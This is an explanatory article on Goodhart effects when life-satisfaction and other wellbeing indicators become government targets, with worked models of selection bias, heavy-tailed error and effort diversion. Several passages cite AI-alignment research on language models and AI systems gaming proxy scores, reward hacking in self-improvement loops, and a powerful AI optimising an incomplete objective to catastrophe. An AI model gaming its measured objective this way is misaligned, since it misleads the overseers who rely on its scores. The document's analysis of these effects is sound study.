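# Goodhart effects when population wellbeing indicators become targets

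## Wellbeing indicators and what changes when they become targets

A wellbeing indicator is a statistic meant to show how well a population is living. Most rich countries now collect at least one, usually by asking a sample of people how satisfied they are with their lives and averaging the answers. An indicator becomes a target when someone is told to raise it or rewarded for reaching a given value. The number can then rise because lives have improved, or for reasons that have little to do with anyone's life. A Goodhart effect is the weakening or reversal of the link between a number and the goal behind it once people pursue the number. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British monetary economist who described one such case in 1975.

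Wellbeing is prone to Goodhart effects because nobody can observe it directly. Any indicator of it is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* gives "indicator" much the same technical meaning, and adds that people often use the word loosely for any data on social conditions. The pressure on the proxy may come from a minister, a hospital manager or an AI system. Each is an optimizer, the general term for any person, agency or system that searches for actions that raise a given number.

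### The indicators in use

The leading candidate is the life satisfaction question. In the British version, as given in *A Happy Choice* (Frijters, Clark and colleagues, 2019), the interviewer asks "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays" and the respondent picks a whole number from 0, "not at all", to 10, "completely". Britain's Office for National Statistics has included the question in its surveys since 2011, alongside others on happiness, anxiety and whether life feels worthwhile. People find it easy to answer. In two long-running household surveys, one British and one German, only about one per cent of the answers are missing, a lower share than for questions about income.

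Self-reported happiness is attractive as an indicator partly because respondents decide for themselves what counts. *Measuring Progress* (O'Connor, 2022) gives the example of American women, whose reported happiness has fallen since the 1970s even though their conditions have improved in many ways, including a narrower pay gap. Experts who built a measure from wages and employment would probably have recorded a gain.

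A composite index combines several indicators into a single number by weighting and adding them. The United Nations' Human Development Index, for example, combines income, health and education. Choosing the weights takes judgement and is easy to get wrong. Okun's misery index adds the inflation rate to the unemployment rate, which treats a percentage point of either as equally harmful, but O'Connor cites survey evidence that unemployment does nearly twice as much harm as inflation. A dashboard avoids weights by showing indicators side by side, but readers must then decide what to make of figures that move in opposite directions. A government can also pick out the indicators that suit its story, especially from a set as large as the 232 for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

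All of these indicators compete with an older stand-in for wellbeing, gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces. Politicians and journalists have long treated GDP per person as a measure of national progress, although Simon Kuznets, who pioneered the measurement of GDP, repeatedly warned that it does not measure national wellbeing. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin found that Americans' reported happiness had not risen between 1956 and 1970, although GDP had grown by nearly half. Economists still disagree about how general that pattern is.

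### Why people want wellbeing as a goal

Frijters and colleagues write that people in the West have taken it for granted for about three centuries that the state should try to make its population happier. The debate, they say, has been over whether to aim at happiness itself or to rely on proxies such as growth and physical health. Richard Layard, one of the four economists who wrote the paper, has argued elsewhere that people want income, health and even freedom for the sake of a satisfying life. If so, a government that maximises income is pursuing only one means to a satisfying life and may not make people more satisfied.

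Aiming at life satisfaction would change what governments spend money on. In British survey data, all the factors analysed together explain only 19 per cent of the differences in life satisfaction between adults. A diagnosis of depression or anxiety accounts for 46 per cent of that explained share, and household income for 10 per cent. These correlations do not establish what a given treatment would achieve, but they suggest putting more emphasis on mental health services and not assuming that economic growth will be enough.

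The paper also offers a procedure. Take the budget as fixed, estimate how much happiness each possible policy would add, divide by its net cost, and fund policies from the top of the ranking down until the money runs out. The last policy to get in sets a critical ratio, λ, and after that an official can judge any new proposal on its own:

extra happiness ÷ net cost > λ

The precedent is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, a unit that combines length of life with health. Health economists derived the early versions from surveys in which people rated imaginary states of health. Critics found fault with them, researchers improved them, and British government departments now have agreed values for a QALY. Frijters and colleagues conclude that an imperfect measure can still improve decisions, provided a better one can replace it.

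There is fairly good evidence that people's answers to wellbeing questions are meaningful. Friends and relatives who guess how happy someone is tend to agree with that person's own rating. Workers with low job satisfaction are more likely to quit later, unhappy spouses are more likely to separate, and people with higher scores tend to live longer. The same paper acknowledges weaknesses, including that people can lie and that survey designers can easily manipulate the results. It does not dwell on the fact that the supporting evidence comes mostly from research surveys in which nobody's job or budget depended on the score. This evidence therefore leaves open whether the answers would stay as informative under pressure.

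### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. The Bank of England had found what looked like a stable relationship between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates, and expected to use it to guide policy. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to managing money. Banks competed much harder for deposits under the new rules, and within a couple of years the relationship for the broad measure of money had broken down. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of the 1975 paper, calls the experience with this approach "troublesome and at times unhappy". He generalised that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes", as Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote him in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

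Goodhart's law is a claim about relationships between variables, and it can hold even when nobody is dishonest. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that a regularity may be genuine but depend on the institutions in force when researchers collected the data, which a new policy can change. Fabian, Agarwala and colleagues (2021), in *Wellbeing Public Policy Needs More Theory*, apply the same worry to happiness research. Countries and periods with more progressive taxes tend to show higher life satisfaction. The reason might be that such taxes dampen competition for status, that they go with greater trust between people, or that governments which tax progressively also tend to spend more on social security. A government that made taxes more progressive but cut social security could find that the old correlation did not predict the result.

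Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, had a similar idea. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell with noticing the problem first and Goodhart with finding it independently. According to Campbell's law, the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure on people to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely it is to distort the activity it was meant to monitor. School tests were one of his examples. Scores may be a fair guide to what pupils know under ordinary teaching, but when teachers teach to the test, the scores lose their value as information and the teaching suffers as well. Goodhart's statement does not cover this harm to the activity being measured. Campbell also treated the damage as a matter of degree, so some uses of an indicator may do little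 harm.

In the later, best-known version, a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once people turn it into a target. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, attributes this wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her paper *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) describes the audit of British universities as having "a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits". The slogan applies to any measure and any target, and it doesn't allow for a measure becoming only somewhat worse.

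Taken literally, Goodhart's law is false. The essay *goodhart as epistemologist* gives the example of a thermostat, which both measures and targets room temperature without making temperature a bad measure of warmth. Similarly, a campaign to eliminate smallpox can count infections to tell whether it is succeeding. On the essay's reading, the law applies where policy relies on proxies for the internal states of complex systems, which nobody can observe directly. Life satisfaction is such a state. If the goal is people's own verdict on their lives, a life satisfaction question comes close to measuring the goal itself, as infection counts do for smallpox. But a survey collects only a report of that verdict, and someone who privately thinks 6 can say 8.

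### From a life to a published figure

Many steps separate people's lives from a national wellbeing average. In an invented town of ten adults, eight would answer 7 to the life satisfaction question and two would answer 2, so the true mean is 6.0.

Survey organisations choose respondents from a sampling frame, a list or population meant to stand for everyone. If the two unhappy residents live in a hostel that the frame leaves out, the published mean is 7.0, even though nobody's life has changed. Some people cannot answer the questions themselves. For young children and patients with severe Alzheimer's disease, Frijters and colleagues suggest using ratings by carers.

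Respondents then have to turn a feeling into a number, and the way they do this is called scale use. Suppose the eight contented residents say 8 instead of 7, which raises the mean to 6.8. An official may have hinted that a high score would be good for the town, or the survey's earlier questions may have put them in a cheerful mood. Their scale use may also have shifted without anyone influencing them. Fabian and colleagues call such a shift over time scale norming, as distinct from adaptation, in which the feeling itself changes. Scale norming can also work against a government, because people whose lives improve may come to need a better life before they answer 7, and the average will then hide a real gain.

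Next, a clerk records the answers. Entering one of the 2s as a 5 raises the mean to 6.3. The analyst who then calculates the town's score can report 7 without changing any responses by publishing the median (the middle answer) instead of the mean. With a composite index, the analyst can also change the weights.

Most of these manoeuvres, when deliberate, are gaming, which means raising the reported number in ways that do not serve the goal behind it. Effort diversion moves work from unmeasured tasks to measured ones, whether or not anyone is dishonest. It can produce a real rise in life satisfaction at the expense of something the survey question misses, such as social justice or the environment, which are O'Connor's examples. In an international study from the 1960s, fewer than a tenth of people named social equity or national and international affairs as important to their own wellbeing,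 so a government that focused on raising the average could neglect those things for years before the score fell.

Small errors at these steps can move the national mean as much as a major policy success. In the British estimates that Frijters and colleagues collect, losing a job lowers a person's life satisfaction by 0.46 points. If regaining a job raises it by the same amount, moving five in every hundred adults from unemployment into work, which would be an enormous success, would raise the national mean by about 0.023 through the effect on those five. The mean would rise slightly more if one respondent in forty answered one point higher for any reason.

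### Monitoring, guiding and rewarding

The pressure on a wellbeing indicator depends on how people use it. A statistical office is only monitoring if it publishes average life satisfaction every year and attaches no consequences to the result. Ministers would rather see the figure rise than fall, but few people gain much when it rises, and those who do seldom run the survey.

More depends on wellbeing measures when governments use them to make decisions. In 2018 the British Treasury accepted wellbeing as a valid aim in the Green Book, its manual for appraising policies, and Bhutan and New Zealand have also brought wellbeing measures into policymaking. Under the λ rule, a programme gets money if its estimated effect is large enough, so the department that runs it has a reason to prefer the question wording, follow-up date and comparison group that make the effect look larger. The national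 average may remain accurate even as the estimates used to set budgets become inflated. Frijters and colleagues propose that the government keep an open list of its best current estimates and the studies they come from, so that critics who doubt a figure have a specific estimate to improve on.

The incentive to distort an indicator is strongest when pay, promotion or funding depends on the reported number. Everyone involved, from sampling to publication, may then have a stake in the result or a superior who does, and an improvement in the number alone brings the same reward as a real one. Elections are a partial exception. Frijters and colleagues report that wellbeing predicts support for the governing party better than economic conditions do, but voters presumably respond to how their lives are going, so a minister gains little with them by inflating a statistic.

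Life satisfaction surveys have mostly been used for monitoring. O'Connor (2022) considered it possible that respondents would answer strategically to influence politics but knew of no evidence that they do. This is mildly reassuring at best, because respondents have rarely had a reason to do so. Governments have given much more weight to GDP and hospital waiting times, to the point where officials' promotions and managers' jobs depended on them. How people responded is the closest available evidence of what a serious happiness target might bring.

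Experience with targets for objective measures, such as hospital waiting times, applies only partly to subjective wellbeing. O'Connor notes that third parties can independently verify an objective measure, whereas a subjective one depends on standards inside the respondent's head. An auditor can check a recorded wait against the patient's arrival time but cannot establish that someone who rated their wellbeing 8 should have answered 6. However, hospitals record their own waits and local officials supply much of the data on their own economies, while the answers to a national wellbeing survey come from thousands of people, most of whom do not work for the official being judged. The survey is therefore harder for insiders to falsify, but false answers are harder to detect.

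## Why hard selection on an imperfect measure misleads

A measure can mislead the people who use it even when every estimate is honest and right on average. The simplest model of how this happens is one equation:

M = G + error

Suppose a ministry pilots 100 policies and surveys the people affected. The goal, G, is how far a policy's true effect on life satisfaction lies above or below that of the average policy. The measure, M, is the survey estimate of G, and the error is M − G. The ministry expands the policy with the highest M. Assume that G and the error each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Assume also that they are independent, so the survey is no more likely to overrate a bad policy than a good one.

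Half the variation in M then comes from G and half from the error, so a policy's expected G is M/2. The winner's score depends on how high the best of many draws tends to be. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 2.51 standard deviations for the best of 100, and a formula from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues' *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (2024) gives about 3.86 for the best of 10,000. M's standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, so the winners' scores are 1.41 times these figures.

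| Policies tried | Winner's measured value (M) | Winner's true value (G) | Winner's true value if M had no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.86 |

If one unit is a tenth of a point on the 0-to-10 scale, the policy that scores best out of 100 appears to add 0.35 points but really adds 0.18. The best of 10,000 appears to add 0.55 points but really adds 0.27. With more policies to choose from, the ministry overstates the benefit by more, but people are better off. In this model, it is therefore worth considering more policies, provided the ministry discounts the apparent benefit of the one it picks. Halving the standard deviation of the measurement error would also help, raising the true benefit of the best of 100 from 0.18 to 0.22 points.

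### Overstatement without dishonesty

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, trace this kind of disappointment to the act of choosing. Each estimate may be unbiased on its own, but the policy with the highest estimate is likely to be one whose error happened to be favourable. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the size of the overstatement when the quantities are normal:

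overstatement = √(error variance × (1 − reliability)) × expected maximum of N standard normal draws

Reliability is the share of the variation in M that comes from G. In the example it is one half, which gives √0.5 × 2.51 = 1.77 for 100 policies, as in the table.

This is the easiest Goodhart effect to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, advises readers to "just use Bayes", which here means multiplying each score by its reliability. If all the scores are equally reliable, the same policy still ranks first, and the ministry just promises a smaller improvement. If reliability varies, as it does between small and large samples, the correction can change which policy ranks first. For example, if individual answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, a town's average has a standard error of 0.2 with 100 respondents and 0.04 with 2,500. Small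 towns will therefore be overrepresented at both ends of a league table even if life is equally good everywhere.

A fixed threshold has a similar weakness, because a harmful change can pass it by luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses this problem in AI systems that keep whichever revision of themselves scores best. The same reasoning applies to wellbeing policy. If a policy lowers life satisfaction by 0.1 points and the trial's error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the policy has a 16 per cent chance of showing a gain. When it does, the error averages 0.153 points, so the policy appears to add about 0.05 points on average. A treasury that funds every proposal above a critical ratio will therefore fund some harmful ones, and more of them if most proposals are bad.

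### When errors have heavier tails than the goal

The example's reassuring result, that the real gain keeps growing, depends on the tails of the two distributions, the far ends where the extreme values are. In a normal distribution, extreme values quickly become negligible. An error above 4 standard deviations is about 700 times rarer than one above 2. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are rare but not negligible. Under one power law, a common heavy-tailed form, doubling the size of an error makes it only eight times rarer, however large it already is.

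*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that M and G can become negatively correlated among the top scores when the error has a heavier tail than the goal. This happens because a bad policy needs a larger error than a good one to reach the top, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the more the actual error exceeds it on average. Suppose a policy needs a score of at least 10 to pass, and errors follow the power law just described, so that errors above any high threshold average one and a half times that threshold. Policies with a true value of 0 need an error of at least 10, and those that pass have an average score of 15. Policies with a true value of 1 need an error of only 9, and those that pass have an average score of 1 + 13.5 = 14.5, which is lower even though the policies are better.

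In their calculations for a goal with an upper limit and a power-law error, stricter selection at first raises the expected value of the goal, then sharply lowers it until it returns to the average without selection. A ministry that selected this hard would do no better than one that chose at random, but it would do no worse as long as the error is independent of the goal. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the correlation between M and the goal among the top scores approaches 1, and M is an excellent guide.

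The point at which selection becomes too strict depends heavily on these assumptions. For a limited goal, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that a correlation of 0.9 between M and G justifies selecting no more narrowly than about the top half. They suggest that selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. But when they made the error very small and gave the goal a power-law tail thinner than the error's, the harm appeared only at about the top one in four million. With the same amount of error and a limited goal, their warning would apply at about the top one in 256.

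### What a heavy-tailed error looks like in a survey

Most of the error in a large wellbeing survey is light-tailed, because averaging many people's answers cancels out their individual quirks. Averaging does not cancel errors that respondents share. If any two respondents' errors have a correlation of 0.01, averaging 1,000 answers is no more precise than averaging 91 independent ones. A change to the questionnaire affects everyone at once, so it can produce a far larger error than sampling would.

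Gallup's daily poll of 1,000 Americans asked people to place their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. Deaton (2012), in *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans*, used the answers to track the country's wellbeing through the 2008 crisis and after. The largest change in the average was a rise on 6 April 2009. GDP per person would have had to more than double to account for it, and nothing in that day's news could explain a rise that large. Deaton found that the largest movements came from changes in the order of the questions. Asking about politics before the ladder question lowered people's ratings by far more than the worst of the crisis did.

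A hypothetical league table shows how such errors affect selection. Ten thousand towns report the change in their average life satisfaction. True changes and sampling errors each have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and a new questionnaire adds a full point to the reported change in 50 randomly chosen towns. Those 50 towns will typically take the top 50 places, though their average true change is about zero. The next 50 report an average gain of about 0.41 points, of which about 0.20 is real, so on average they improved more than the towns ranked above them.

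An average on a 0-to-10 scale cannot have a power-law tail, because no error can exceed 10 points, so the theorems about the limit of ever-stricter selection do not literally apply. But large errors are probably still more common than large improvements, and that is what matters for a ministry. National averages seldom move far in a year, so a jump of half a point is more likely to come from a change in the survey than from a change in people's lives.

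### When the error depends on the goal

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a Goodhart effect weak when further selection is useless and strong when it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. They added the label "benign" for cases where M stops being informative among the top scores but G keeps rising, as with the ministry's 100 policies. For normal distributions, they proved that the effect stays benign when error and goal are correlated, provided the goal varies more than the error. They call an effect "strong" only when the goal falls to its lowest possible value, which is worse than a negative correlation. They constructed an example in which large errors occur with low values of the goal, so selecting for a high M selects for a low G.

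El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that tighter selection can make the expected value of the goal fall without limit, even if the measurement error averages zero at every level of the goal. This can happen when the error's tail is heaviest for the worst outcomes. A wellbeing survey could have a mild version of this problem if frightened people gave the least reliable answers, because some of the worst places to live would then be among those with the most overstated scores.

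Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found that selection can backfire without any heavy tails. They studied language models that generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. If wrong answers score lower on average but their scores vary more, a longer list of candidates helps at first, but eventually the best wrong answer outscores the best right one. Their estimate of the number of candidates at which this happens is

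n* = exp[(difference in means)² ÷ (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

Suppose sound policies score 1.5 units higher on average than gimmicks, with standard deviations of 1 for sound policies and 1.5 for gimmicks. The formula gives a rough estimate of 90 candidates of each kind for the crossing, and the more accurate approximation from Balakrishnan and colleagues gives about 450. Few governments pilot that many policies, but a computer searching through variations on a policy could easily consider more.

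Two recent papers differ in emphasis on how much optimization pressure is safe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy causes catastrophe unless its designers specify the proxy in astronomical detail. It also proves that, for any level of detail, some proxy lets a sufficiently constrained agent improve on the present. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimization. Both papers give a ministry reason to watch for the point at which higher scores stop bringing real gains. Detecting that point requires some evidence about G that does not come from M.

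### Four types of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four types of Goodhart effect by what makes the measure diverge from the goal. The ministry's overrated winner is an example of the regressional type, in which selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. They regard this type as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

Extremal effects arise when selection leads to conditions unlike those in which researchers observed the link between the measure and wellbeing. Among ordinary districts, a higher average score may well mean better lives, but in a district that reports 9.8 out of 10, people may be afraid of the interviewer. Conventional checks on the data offer limited protection. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a predictive model that is accurate on average and rests on randomised data, with separate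 samples for fitting and checking. The treatment with the highest predicted benefit lies where data are sparse, and none of that benefit is real.

In the causal type, the government's own action breaks the link between the indicator and wellbeing. Suppose healthy people are more satisfied and more likely to join sports clubs, so that club membership is a fair indicator of satisfaction. If the government enrols everyone in a club, membership rises but health may not. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even when the government understands the relationships perfectly.

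The adversarial type involves other people who have their own goals. A mayor whose bonus depends on the town's score might send out tax rebates the week before the survey. People can also exploit the other types on purpose. An agency with a programme that has no effect could run 20 small trials, each with a standard error of 0.1 points, and accurately report only the best. On average, that trial would show a gain of 0.19 points, enough to win funding under many rules.

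### What the model leaves out

M = G + error describes a choice among options whose errors are already fixed. But people who know that a score has consequences can change their answers, and the effect depends on how the government uses the score. If residents of every town answer half a point higher, a league table stays the same because, as Arbuzov notes, a shift that everyone shares doesn't affect a ranking. But a national target set at a fixed value becomes half a point easier to reach. If only some towns inflate their answers, those towns move up the league table.

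Policies can also change the measure's error. A school programme that teaches gratitude may make pupils happier, or it may teach them that they should answer 8 on a wellbeing survey. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a related problem with an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it has already shown. The measure they used to choose between versions of the algorithm underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 versions, the measure correlated at 0.8 with the goal, which would usually be considered good for a proxy. Yet the version that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer this as an illustration, and a different simulation might have produced a smaller gap. Maier and colleagues expect such feedback to grow as AI systems gain more influence over their users, but consider the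 theory too preliminary to build on.

The model also holds each policy's true value fixed, but officials who work to raise M have less time for other work.

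## How rewarding measured results draws effort from the rest

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduces its theory of effort diversion with a dispute about teachers' pay. Supporters of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to teach to the test, as Campbell had warned, and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Economists' standard model of incentive pay had a single task, so it could not show effort moving from one task to another. Holmstrom and Milgrom added more tasks and found that the critics could be right even if the teachers were honest and the test was accurate.

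### The multitask model

In the simplest version, an agent divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that it cannot. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured work. More effort on one task makes an extra unit of the other harder. The agent also gets some satisfaction from the work and will do some of both tasks without a bonus. Earlier models usually ignored this voluntary effort because it didn't affect the best contract when there was only one task. With two tasks it matters a great deal, because a bonus for the measured task can displace voluntary effort on the other.

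Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus:

s = (B1 − B2 × C12/C22) ÷ [1 + rσ² × (C11 − C12²/C22)]

B1 and B2 are the benefits to the employer of one more unit of each task. C11 and C22 are the rates at which each task gets harder as the agent does more of it, and C12 is the rate at which work on one task makes the other harder. σ² is the variance of the measurement error, and r is how much the agent dislikes risk.

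The numerator of the formula is the employer's net gain from one more unit of measured work. That unit raises the cost of the last unit of unmeasured work by C12, so the agent does C12/C22 fewer units of unmeasured work. The employer gains B1 but loses B2 × C12/C22. If the loss is as large as the gain, the best bonus is zero. The denominator reduces the bonus when the measure is noisy, because a cautious agent wants higher pay in return for an unpredictable income.

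If the loss is larger than the gain, the formula gives a negative bonus, which is a fine for good measured performance. But an agent who can easily perform badly on purpose would do so to avoid the fine. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the best bonus can then be zero, even for a useful task that the employer measures perfectly.

They also prove a stronger result for an agent who cares only about total effort, not how it is divided. Any bonus on the measured task, however small, then draws all the effort away from the other one. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes a renovation on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without some of the unmeasured effort, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, which leaves the builder willing to divide the time as the owner asks.

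### A worked case

Suppose an official in a small town works on services that raise this year's life satisfaction score (t1) and on flood defences (t2), which few residents think about when they answer a survey. The official's cost of effort is

cost = ½(t1² + t2²) + ½·t1·t2

and the last term makes the tasks compete. The official values each task at 1 per unit and receives a bonus of s on t1 only. The official keeps adding effort to each task until the cost of one more unit equals its reward:

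t1 + ½·t2 = 1 + s

t2 + ½·t1 = 1

Solving these gives t1 = (2 + 4s)/3 and t2 = (2 − 2s)/3. Suppose also that the town's welfare is √(t1·t2), so welfare requires both kinds of work.

| Bonus (s) | Measured work (t1) | Unmeasured work (t2) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus raises welfare, with the largest gain, 6 per cent, at a bonus of 0.25. At 0.5, measured work has doubled but welfare is back to its original level, and at 1, measured work has tripled and welfare is zero. Measured work rises by the same amount for every increase in the bonus, so a ministry that watched only the score could not tell when welfare began to fall. Total effort also rises, from 1.33 to 2, so the fall in welfare does not come from the official working less.

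Holmstrom and Milgrom also count the official's own costs and satisfaction as part of the benefit, which would reduce the best bonus to about 0.12. If the score is noisy enough that rσ² equals 1, the best bonus falls to about 0.09.

The harm depends on two assumptions. If welfare were t1 + t2, more services could make up for the missing flood defences, and every increase in the bonus would raise welfare. If the last term in the cost were negative, work on each task would make the other easier, and a bonus of 0.5 would increase the unmeasured work from 2 to 2.33. This could happen with a life satisfaction target if treating depression also helped people to look after their children. A target is therefore most dangerous when it competes for staff and money with essential work that the score doesn't measure.

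One remedy is to divide the work differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two agents should give one the easily measured tasks and a strong bonus, and give the other the remaining tasks. The town could give the flood defences to a separate engineer on a fixed salary. This would protect the engineer's time, but not the budget if the first official controlled it.

Some business contracts fit the model. Fast-food chains typically let franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of their sales revenue, but pay no explicit bonus to the managers of very similar restaurants that the chains own. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that this is because franchisees own the business and so have a reason to protect its long-term value, whereas a manager with a sales bonus might neglect it. However, firms chose these contracts and may have had other reasons for doing so. Waiting-time targets in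 English hospitals allow a more direct test of whether public employees divert effort.

### What life satisfaction answers may underweight

Life satisfaction may not be immune to this problem. Respondents can take everything they care about into account, but Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2019) doubt that a single question captures all of it. Their paper, *Self-reported wellbeing indicators are a valuable complement to traditional economic indicators*, comments on Frijters and colleagues' case for life satisfaction as the goal of government. They define wellbeing as what people would choose for themselves if they were fully informed and thinking clearly.

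Miles Kimball's blog post *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law* includes a passage on Goodhart's law that he and his co-authors cut from the comment. If people's ratings give less weight to the future, to foreigners or to income than their real preferences do, a government that maximises life satisfaction on a fixed budget may spend too little on education, foreign aid or income support, even if nobody cheats. Life satisfaction may be a good guide to wellbeing before the government targets it, then become a worse one as spending moves towards whatever the ratings overweight.

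The size of the loss depends on how wrong the score's weights are. Suppose a government divides 100 units of money between present services, x, and education, y. People's wellbeing is √(x·y), which weights the two equally, but the survey score is x^0.8 × y^0.2. An even split gives 50 on both measures. An 80 to 20 split gives the highest score, 61, but lowers wellbeing to 40. If the score's weights were 0.6 and 0.4, the government would choose a 60 to 40 split and wellbeing would fall only to 49, so a moderate error in the weights does little harm in this example.

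### Evidence from people's choices

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, looked for such errors by comparing what people would choose with what they thought would make them happier. They surveyed 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a nationally representative telephone survey, and 633 students at Cornell University. One scenario offered a choice between a job that paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep and one that paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and allowed about 6 hours of sleep. Most respondents said which option they thought would give them a happier or more satisfying life, and also which they would choose.

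The two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time on average. The disagreements mostly went in the same direction, as these examples show. The Cornell figures leave out students who expected no difference in happiness.

| Options and respondents | Happier with the first, would choose the second | Happier with the second, would choose the first |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep or income, Denver | 12% | 1% |
| Sleep or income, national sample | 7% | 1% |
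| Sleep or income, Cornell | 23% | 1% |
| Friends or income, Denver | 14% | 2% |
| Family or money, Cornell | 12% | 5% |
| Interest or career, Cornell | 35% | 3% |
| Apple or orange, Cornell | 3% | 2% |

The researchers included the fruit choice as a check because they expected happiness to be the only consideration. In all seven scenarios involving money, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. This suggests that wellbeing surveys give income too little weight. The students also rated the options on 11 other aspects of life. Their own happiness was by far the best predictor of what they would choose, but a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status also mattered.

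Some of the disagreement may come from the survey itself, because people who answer two similar questions may assume that their answers should differ. When separate groups answered each question, the share favouring an option differed between the two questions by an average of 7.4 percentage points, compared with 10.8 when the same people answered both. Only 7 per cent of the students said any such reversals they had made were mistakes, though 23 per cent thought they would regret them.

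American women's reported happiness has fallen since the 1970s. In a pilot question, researchers asked students to compare a world in which women had gained political and economic freedoms with one in which they had not. Significantly more students chose the world with the freedoms while expecting to be happier without them than did the opposite. The reported fall in happiness may therefore be accurate but still a poor guide to whether women would want to give up those freedoms.

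The same group also studied a real decision, summarised in Benjamin and colleagues' 2019 comment. They surveyed 561 American medical students who had just submitted their rankings of hospital training programmes. They estimated how much of one feature, such as prestige, the students would give up for another, first from the rankings and then from the students' predictions of their happiness or life satisfaction. The two sets of estimates typically differed by 60 per cent or more. The difference matters for a treasury that ranks policies by their effect on life satisfaction per pound, because the ranking relies on trade-offs estimated from wellbeing data.

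### The case for the single question

Frijters and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion from the 2012 study. They point out that the share of people who chose against their predicted happiness exceeded 25 per cent in only one of 17 comparisons, and that the students' predicted happiness explained 38 per cent of the variation in their choices. Adding the 11 other aspects raised this only to 41 per cent. Life satisfaction also did better than its closest rivals in that study. In Denver, people's choices conflicted with their predicted life satisfaction 11 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for each of two happiness questions. The Happier Lives Institute's *The measurement of wellbeing* (2019) likewise recommends life satisfaction as the most suitable measure, although not an ideal one.

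These averages are less reassuring for a government with a target than for a researcher who wants to know how people's lives are going. In the choice between following an interest and pursuing a practical career, 38 per cent of the students chose against their predicted happiness, the only comparison above 25 per cent. This was one of four scenarios that the researchers modelled on important decisions in students' lives, and the average across those four was about 26 per cent. A government that maximises life satisfaction will also look for policies with an unusually large effect on the score, and these may be the ones where the score and people's preferences differ most.

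The deeper disagreement is about whether people's choices or their reported life satisfaction better show how much income matters. Someone who takes a better-paid job despite expecting to be less happy may care about things other than happiness, or may be making a mistake. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues acknowledge that some psychologists interpret similar results as mistakes. If those psychologists are right, life satisfaction may give income about the right weight, while people's choices give it too much. Frijters and colleagues nevertheless see a disadvantage in using life satisfaction, because income seems to affect it too little given how hard people work for higher incomes.

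The evidence of underweighting is strongest for income. The study did not test whether people's answers neglect foreigners, and it touched on the future only indirectly, for example when students explained that they had put long-term career success above short-lived happiness. In a later review, *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2024) still thought that using such data in policy would probably require more data and research.

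### An optimizer that cares only about the score

A broader index would reduce the problem but probably not remove it. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues started work on one with a list of over 100 possible survey questions and later expanded it to over 2,000 aspects of wellbeing. Any practical index would have to leave most of these out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when a powerful AI system maximises an objective that omits some things people value. Unlike the town official, the system has no attachment to the omitted tasks and does not tire.

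In the model, the state of the world has L attributes, and people are better off with more of any of them. The system's objective counts only J of these, where J is less than L. Resources are limited, and every attribute uses some of them. Each attribute cannot fall below a set minimum. The system improves its objective step by step and eventually gets as close to the maximum as the resources allow.

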